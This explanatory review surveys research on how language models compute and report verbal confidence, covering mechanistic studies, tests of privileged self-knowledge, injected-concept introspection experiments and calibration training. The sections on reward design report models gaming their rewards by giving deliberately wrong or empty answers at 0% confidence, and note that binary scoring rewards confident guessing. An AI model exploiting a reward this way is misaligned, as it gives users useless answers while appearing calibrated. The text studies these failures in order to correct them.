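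In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions together with its own answers. Each answer was followed by a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. Gemma's hidden state at each token cannot draw on later tokens, so at the line break it can contain information about the question and answer but not about the request for a rating. If Gemma works out its confidence only when asked, the hidden state at the line break should contain nothing that affects the rating.

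The team first used steering, which means pushing the hidden states towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence, as in the experiment on declining questions. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 (the last is layer 61). Steering at the final colon also worked, but mainly in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information reaches the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the point just before the answer, where Gemma computes the answer's first token. The rating therefore doesn't seem to reuse the signals that produced the answer.

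In the next experiment, the team took answers that Gemma was confident about and replaced the activity at the answer tokens with average activity, to remove the information about what the model had answered. Its confidence rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time, a method called patching. Restoring the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, and restoring the colon brought back nearly all of it. Restoring the token after the line break had almost no effect.

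The model's state at the line break might still record only the answer's content. To check this, the researchers copied that state from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the opposite direction raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused some disruption but no comparable shift, so the copied state must have carried confidence as well as content.

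Finally, the team traced how confidence information reaches the rating by blocking some tokens from drawing on others. When they blocked the colon from drawing on the question and the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed up to 21%, and blocking the line break from drawing on the answer, in earlier layers, changed about 20%. So Gemma seems to gather its confidence from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when it writes a rating.

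This is probably not the only route, since each cut left most ratings unchanged. With a longer set of instructions, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the tokens in between. The researchers consider storage and retrieval the main mechanism in the cases they studied, but do not rule out others. They found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and on questions from mathematics and other subjects. In Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, information about confidence was spread across the written reasoning, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

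The stored evaluation also contains information beyond token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. But the extra information did not make the ratings more accurate, as their AUROC2 was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Some of what goes into the ratings has little to do with whether the answer is right.

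### Why the number comes out too high

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers that a model had rated highly and replaced them with the correct ones, changing nothing else in the conversation. In some cases the model's stated confidence fell sharply, even though the answer was now correct. By comparing the network's activity before and after the replacement in these cases, they could identify which components had been raising the confidence rating.

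Most of the components behind this inflation were in the middle and later layers. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections in each network reproduced more than 70% of the effect, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Largely the same components were involved across different sets of questions, so the inflation seems to be a general tendency of each model.

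These components don't seem to detect whether an answer is true. In one example, Qwen wrongly identified the politician Henry Feilden as an architect. Its confidence fell by a similar amount whether the researchers replaced "architect" with "politician", with the plausible but wrong "priest", or with "board game". Its confidence depended on whether the answer was the one it had given. This result needs some caution because the team had selected cases in which substituting the true answer lowered confidence. In other cases the true answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different.

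*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias. Models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the ratings by steering ten of the components away from overconfidence. On one set of questions about little-known facts, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. But when the team increased the steering strength on Llama from 0.5 to 0.6, its calibration error fell from 0.06 to 0.02 while its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy hadn't changed, so Llama's ratings had almost certainly become worse at separating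 right answers from wrong ones, and closer to those of machine B, which gives every case the same number.

The two sets of experiments are compatible, because a model could evaluate its answer, store the result, and then inflate it when stating its confidence. If the inflation were the same for every answer, relabelling the numbers would correct it, as with machine C. Zhao and colleagues also tried a standard relabelling method, which reduced Llama's calibration error to 0.008 on the same questions.

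### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Both get the same 40 easy questions right and the same 40 hard ones wrong. Of the remaining 20, each model gets ten right, and these are the ten the other model gets wrong. Before answering each question, each model predicts whether it will get it right. Both say yes to the easy questions and no to the hard ones, and pick yes or no with equal chance for the remaining 20.

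Each model's yeses and noes have an AUROC2 of 0.90, an excellent score for self-knowledge, even though they don't indicate which of the 20 contested questions that model can answer. The second model's yeses and noes would predict the first model's results equally well. You can't detect this by scoring one model at a time. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) draws the same distinction between how sure one model is and how hard a problem is for a whole population of models.

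One cue to a question's difficulty is how famous its subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence as 5 for questions about famous subjects and 3 for questions about obscure ones. On the obscure questions, a model's confidence was slightly higher when it knew the answer, but knowing the answer accounted for only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Claude's confidence was related about equally to fame and actual knowledge, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama relied more on fame.

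To do better than this, a model needs privileged access. The argument that models have it runs as follows:

1. Models differ in which questions they get right, even among questions that look equally hard.
2. Some of these differences come from inside each model, for example from whether it memorised a particular fact. An observer can't find them in the text of the question and answer.
3. A model's hidden states carry a trace of them, such as a sign that its search for the fact succeeded.
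4. The process that produces the model's confidence report can use this trace.
5. Therefore, the report can predict the model's errors better than an outside observer could from the same text.

Hardly anyone disputes that models differ in what they get right, but researchers disagree about whether a model's hidden states carry a private trace of what it gets right and, if so, whether that trace reaches its stated confidence. The Gemma experiments don't settle this. They show that the model evaluates its answer and uses the evaluation when stating its confidence, but they didn't test whether a different model, reading the same question and answer, would have evaluated the answer equally well.

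### Twenty models with much the same sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested the conclusion of this argument directly. They used 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, the model had to say, yes or no, whether it could answer it. On five of the benchmarks, a model that had answered a question correctly with extra help, such as a relevant passage, also had to say whether it could have done so without the help.

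The analysis assumes that each model places the questions on a scale of difficulty and answers yes to every question below some threshold. If two models use the same scale but different thresholds, the model with the higher threshold answers yes whenever they disagree. If they use different scales, each model answers yes to some questions where the other answers no. The tetrachoric correlation uses this pattern to estimate how similar the scales are, whatever the thresholds.

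On the general-knowledge questions, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The same pattern was weaker on questions about academic subjects and law. Results for mathematics and programming were more scattered, and the method's assumptions did not hold there, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

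The shared scale matched real difficulty only moderately. Its correlation with the models' actual performance was 0.59 across all the general-knowledge questions, but dropped to 0.23 once the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The models could recognise very easy and very hard questions, but were much worse at sorting those in between.

The most important test compared the models two at a time. For every question, Moran and Whiting recorded which model was more confident and which did better, then calculated how closely these matched. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if there is no connection between confidence and performance. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for the harder mathematics benchmark and 0.072 for the easier one.

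Even these small values may not come from self-knowledge. A model that is better overall and says yes more often will produce a positive tau even if its yes answers contain no information about individual questions. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the connection disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one.

That exception arose because many reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, solved it in their written reasoning and then reported how it had gone. The median tau was 0.129 for pairs made up of a reasoning model and an ordinary one, and there was no reliable connection in pairs of the same type. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, because they were looking for an assessment that a model can make without doing the task. It could still be useful in a handoff, since a trial attempt is a good basis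 for deciding whether to pass a problem on, but it takes about as much computation as answering.

The researchers also asked one or two typical models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as a finer measure of confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all 20 models predicted the model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. On general knowledge, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's judgements had an AUROC2 of 0.62, and the group's had 0.75. An average over many models has less random error, which may explain some of the gap. But if Haiku had much private information about its own abilities, the gap should have been smaller.

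The study's main weakness is probably that yes-or-no answers are a crude measure. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure would both answer yes. In the main test, the model also gives its judgement before it answers the question, whereas Gemma's stored evaluation appears only after the answer. In the version with extra help, the model gave its judgement afterwards and the results were similar overall, but that version covered only questions the model had already got right.

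A small experiment with newer models suggests that finer scales don't automatically solve the problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to pick out a teenager's writing and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5's ratings correlated only weakly with being right (0.12), and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. The ratings were a much more reliable guide to which model had produced them than to whether the answer was correct. This was a single, unusual task, so the results may not apply to ordinary questions.

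### A faint private signal in hidden states

A model might hold private information about its own accuracy without reporting it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to look for such information in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

Suppose we want to predict which questions Qwen will get right. One probe reads Qwen's hidden states at the end of the question, before Qwen answers. A second probe makes the same prediction about Qwen from Llama's hidden states for the same question. Llama's states can reflect anything evident from the question, including how hard it looks, but not what Qwen happens to have memorised. If the probe on Qwen's own states does better, those states probably contain information that is private to Qwen.

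Across all questions, there was no consistent advantage. But this test is weak, because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so signs that Llama will succeed also predict Qwen's success fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions as before, but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

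On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of a model and a factual question set. The reported advantage of about 5% means that the model's own probe closed about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, the actual differences for the three original models were between 0.015 and 0.034, on the same scale as AUROC2. For Gemma on trivia, this works out to about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 (chance) for the best outside probe. At the most informative layer, the figures were about 0.56 and 0.48.

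The outside probes were also at a disadvantage. When the two models disagree, any sign that Llama will succeed is a sign that Qwen will fail, but the probe had learned to treat it as a sign that Qwen will succeed. This probably exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still evidence that Llama's hidden states contain something specific to Llama, since the disadvantage wouldn't arise otherwise.

In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage, and on one set of school problems, other models' states gave better predictions in most layers. This is probably because the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any model can pick up from the text, while success on a factual question depends on whether a particular model has learned that fact. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions appeared only about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through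 the network, roughly where other research has found that models retrieve facts.

Even for factual questions, most of the information the probes picked up was not private to the model. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. A model's familiarity with a topic is a good clue to whether it will answer correctly, and other models tend to be familiar with the same topics.

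### Whether the two results conflict

| | Moran and Whiting | Ashuach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | The model's own yes or no | A probe on hidden states |
| Models | 20, many of them commercial | Three small open models and one larger one |
| Comparison | Does the more confident of two models do better? | Do a model's own states predict its success better than another model's do? |
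| Factual questions | Almost no sign of private knowledge | A small advantage |
| Mathematics | A sign only when one model works out the answer first | No advantage |

The two results are compatible because they concern different steps of the argument for privileged access. Ashuach and colleagues found a trace of private knowledge in the models' hidden states, while Moran and Whiting found almost none in the models' reports. The trace may be too weak to change a yes-or-no answer, or the reporting process may not use it. With scores as close to chance as 0.53, the trace would be hard to detect in yes-or-no answers even if the reporting process used all of it. On mathematics, both studies found that models show no private knowledge of their abilities before they start working on a problem.

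Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models. An experiment could record several models' graded confidence after each answer and compare it with probes on their hidden states. This could show where the private information gets lost and whether larger models have more of it. The limited evidence so far is not encouraging, since Qwen 3 32B's advantage was no bigger than the small models'.

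### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from models predicting their own behaviour, not their own accuracy. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first model still predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests it had information missing from the records. The advantage often held only in simple settings.

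Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training also predicted themselves better, on average, than other models predicted them. The models were asked to predict, for instance, the fifth word of their own reply, or which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it over. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

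Song and colleagues, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), point out a problem with such comparisons. Models that learned from different data will have different tendencies. A model may therefore predict itself better than another model does without inspecting anything, just because its guesses and its behaviour come from the same tendencies. To test this, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models gave to those sentences. If a model could inspect its own knowledge of language, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities, but they did not.

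A model that can predict its own answers may still be unable to tell when they are wrong, so predicting behaviour isn't enough for a handoff. For example, a model could predict that it will name Rembrandt as the painter of *Girl with a Pearl Earring* without detecting the error.

### Detecting injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tests models' reports more directly by adding something to their hidden states, so that researchers know what an accurate report should contain. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity in response to a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the result to the model's hidden states while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

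Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The same injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards yes. Models without post-training failed the test because they reported too many injections that hadn't happened.

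Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to error detection. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier hidden states. So Opus seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal activity, which would be a useful way to catch slips.

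Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that the setting is artificial. He sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, rely on internal information instead of the model's own output, and come from an internal representation of that state. He offers only indirect evidence that reports meet the last criterion.

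Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the model may only be detecting that something is odd. They took Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, and added a condition in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models reported injected thoughts in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

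This is a strong objection to treating the reports as a view of the model's inner workings. It doesn't show that Claude would make the same mistake, though, because outsiders couldn't run the experiment on Claude. A general sense of oddness also wouldn't explain how Claude named the right concept, but the injected concept might, because it makes the model more likely to write related words.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better, so the models didn't need privileged access to those states. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and that the model represent its own states as states. A rule that prints a warning whenever internal activity passes some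 limit would detect many injections without representing states in this way.

A handoff doesn't require introspection in this strong sense. If a simple alarm for unusual activity went off before most errors, an engineer could use it. But the reports do need to be reliable, and the evidence that they are is weak. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight open models on reports about changes to their internal activity. Confidence in a report predicted whether it was correct in only two of the models, with scores of 0.65 and 0.59, and the second result was barely distinguishable from chance on a stricter analysis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

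### Setting one cut-off and choosing between models

A model can support a useful handoff rule without any privileged access. In the example with 100 questions, each model gets 50 right. If a model hands over every question to which it says no, it gets 45 of the remaining 50 right, so its accuracy on the questions it keeps is 90%. This requires only an estimate of which questions are hard for models like itself. But engineers have to set the cut-off separately for each model. Moran and Whiting found that a model which said yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, and that the Gemini models were the most overconfident.

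Many companies try to save money or improve accuracy by sending each question to whichever model seems most likely to get it right. If they go by stated confidence in this example, they still get only 50 right answers, because the more confident model is right on only half of the contested questions. They would get 60 if they knew exactly what each model could do. A separate error predictor for each model could get them some of those 10 additional answers.

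A model's confidence doesn't indicate whether the same cases are hard for the person receiving a handoff. If the same scans are hard for a radiologist and the model, a rule that hands off the hard scans will send her the ones she is least likely to read correctly.

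## Training models to report their confidence accurately

Some models carry information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, so developers have tried to train models to report it. This training works well on questions like the training examples and less well on others. It also has to undo some effects of ordinary training, which rewards guessing and a confident tone.

### Why guessing pays

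Pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, favours good calibration because it penalises each prediction using the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after further training.

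A well-calibrated model can still make errors. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out a stranger's, so it must have seen the date in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts it has seen once indicates how many more it has never seen. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it hasn't learned a birthday, but the usual way of grading models discourages this.

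Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then scores higher on average than declining to answer. For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 64 and makes about 36 errors, and a leaderboard will rank it higher. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

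They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. One with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. A threshold of 50% gives the 1-point penalty of the Artificial Analysis test, and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points.

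Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. Testers could then change the threshold and check whether the model starts declining the right questions, which is close to what a handoff requires. Their argument is about incentives, and they offer no experiment showing that new scoring rules change how models behave. The argument is still plausible because developers also use 0-or-1 scoring to train models to reason.

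### How human preferences reward a confident tone

Many chat models also learn from people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer the raters will prefer. They then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer confident wording, the chat model therefore learns to use it, whether or not the confidence is justified.

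*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters reported fewer errors in answers that sounded more assertive. The cause is hard to establish, since better answers may also sound more assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain, emphatic and hedged statements. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones scored lowest. Human raters also slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text. So the raters were penalising hedges rather than rewarding emphasis, and a model could get higher ratings just by leaving out "I think".

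The bias also affects confidence stated as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred answers with high stated confidence, though some did so more than others. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests showing raters pairs of answers that sound equally assertive, so that tone can't decide the choice. All of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the bias may be smaller or larger in the data that developers use now.

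### Teaching a model its own accuracy

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Here each example contains a question, an answer and an appropriate confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, made the examples from the model's own answers:

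1. Ask the model each question ten times, and record the most common answer and the share of the ten that match it.
2. Group together all questions with the same share, and measure how often the most common answer is right in each group. A share of 8 in 10 might go with an accuracy of only 35%.
3. Write a training example that gives the most common answer, right or wrong, and the group's accuracy as its confidence. Add a small random amount, up to 5 points either way.
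4. Train the model to reproduce these examples.

The random amount had no clear effect on calibration or AUROC2, but it led the model to use more distinct confidence levels. On trivia, GPT-4.1-mini reported 81 levels after training with it and 12 after training without it. The repeated sampling is needed only during training. Afterwards, the model states its confidence in a single reply.

On academic questions, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.05 and its AUROC2 rose from 0.52 to 0.68. On school maths, its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC2 rose from 0.53 to 0.76. On trivia, its calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.08 and its AUROC2 rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC2 can't be a side effect of the model getting better at the questions. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were broadly similar.

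The calibration errors before training look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, and models tend to get those right. They removed them from both the training and test sets. An overconfident model can have a calibration error of 0.75 only if it gets at most a quarter of the questions right, which is a very poor result for GPT-4.1-mini on school maths.

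### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An answer usually scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whether the model states 60% confidence or 100%, so the training does not reward accurate confidence reports.

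Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q. The reward was

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

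This reward seems to leave a loophole. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report 0% confidence and avoid the Brier penalty altogether. But that would earn nothing, and an honest attempt earns more. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p, the average Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. The model therefore scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance accurately.

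Without the point for a right answer, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. An honest attempt with probability p of being right would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is below zero for any uncertain answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had 0% accuracy.

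Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can also open the loophole, although both are strictly proper. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model reports that honestly, the logarithmic penalty averages 0.61, which is more than the 0.30 points the answer gains on average. When the chance of being right is below about 65%, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic score, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier score, it kept trying and was right 34% of the time. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't resort to invalid answers in this way, though it was slightly less accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward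 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) has since found models exploiting such loopholes on practical datasets too.

The Brier reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. Suppose a grader picks the threshold t at random and counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence is above t. A right answer then earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t, which keeps the ratio of penalty to reward at t/(1 − t). Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer with confidence q earns 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q², which are the rewards in the formula above. Training on the Brier reward therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, which is useful if a clinic might change its cut-off later.

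In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions about trivia, science, maths and common sense.

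| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC2 | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC2 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate error predictor | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Right answers and Brier term | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

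Ordinary reinforcement learning left the model reporting confidence above 90% for almost everything, and its AUROC2 fell to chance. The Brier term corrected most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The Brier-trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, while the ordinary model's error was still 0.34 when they had it write one.

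For a handoff, the advantage is less clear. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the ordinary model's answer had an AUROC2 of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the Brier-trained model's reported confidence. In a maths experiment, a separate error predictor reached 0.78 and the Brier-trained model 0.67. On unfamiliar questions, however, the Brier-trained model did best in both experiments. Even so, a calibration error of 0.21 is large, and the model sometimes reported high confidence in answers that contradicted one another. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

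Several papers try to improve on the method. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so a model that never reports 40% can't learn when 40% would be right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that trained models still mostly report the same few values whether their answers are right or wrong, and proposes reading confidence directly from the network instead of having the model write a number. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but also uses confidence that the model states while it is still reasoning. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares each stated confidence with the results of a group of answers to the same question, which gives a steadier target than whether a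 single answer is right.

### What the models learn

A model could improve its confidence reports by learning to detect its errors, or by learning that it is good at arithmetic and bad at law. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to find out which. They trained ten small models with published weights to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They used five sets of questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, some of which were four-option and ten-option versions of the same questions.

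The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read off the probability each model gave to every option. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability on the right option. They also measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

concentration = 1 − H / log M

Concentration is 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, which gives a concentration of 0.88. Accuracy, meaning the probability the model puts on the correct option, is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Concentration is the same in both cases, so a confidence report that tracks concentration will be high even when the model strongly favours a wrong answer.

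For each model and question set, Yax and colleagues fitted a probe at the end of the network and adjusted the network to improve the probe's predictions. They tested the result on topics left out of training. For example, a model trained on subjects such as law and physics had to predict its accuracy on computer science, history and philosophy.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Part of this gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number, especially because the untrained chat models had to give the number without their usual conversation format.

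On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). Most of the ten models behaved similarly.

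Arithmetic might be a special case, because a model could learn simple rules about which sums it gets wrong. But the arithmetic test, which was easy multiplication, was also much closer to its training questions, which included easy addition and harder multiplication. To separate these explanations, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five sets. After training on arithmetic, models' reported confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but concentration on academic and medical questions. After training on academic or medical questions, it tracked concentration on every set, including arithmetic. Familiarity therefore seems to matter more than subject.

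A comparison of individual questions supported this. The researchers measured how close in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. The farther a test question was from those training questions, the more the trained confidence followed concentration instead of accuracy (correlation of 0.49).

The models' confidence began to follow concentration early in training. Later it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical questions the models were trained on, but not on topics left out of training.

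The probe read from the end of the network, where the answer probabilities emerge, so it might have been picking up only their concentration. The researchers therefore repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed concentration, but on arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy much better than concentration. So information about how settled an answer is seems to be available well before the model's output.

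Yax and colleagues call concentration first-person knowledge because it is a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to an observer who learns from examples which topics the model is good at. This suggests that even highly accurate trained confidence may not require privileged access. For a multiple-choice question, an engineer can also calculate concentration directly from the token probabilities, without asking the model, so the training may have added little on new topics. The training could be more useful for open-ended questions, where the alternative is to sample many answers and compare them.

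The researchers suspect that a model can't detect its firmly held mistakes from the inside, since it may have learned a false claim as thoroughly as a true one. Their evidence doesn't go that far, because their models predicted accuracy before answering and without reasoning. Gemma's internal states just after answering did help predict which of its wrong answers it would later reject. Larger models that reason before reporting confidence, like those trained with the Brier reward, might also learn something different.

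### Transfer to new subjects and new tasks

Steyvers and colleagues tested how far confidence training carries over to new subjects by training GPT-4.1-mini on academic questions, school maths and trivia together, then testing it on popular misconceptions, medicine and law. Besides rating its confidence in single answers, the model was shown pairs of questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how well it rated its confidence in single answers after training on ratings alone or on both tasks.

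| Test questions | AUROC2: before | Ratings only | Both | Calibration error: before | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Training on ratings raised AUROC2 by 0.11 to 0.24 on the subjects used in training, but by only 0.04 to 0.06 on new subjects. Calibration improved on medicine and law but got worse on misconceptions. This is roughly what we would expect from the findings of Yax and colleagues. A model's sense of how settled an answer is carries over to new subjects, but its knowledge of how often such answers are right in a given subject doesn't. The training method probably contributes to this difference, because it bases the target confidence on how often the model's repeated answers agree.

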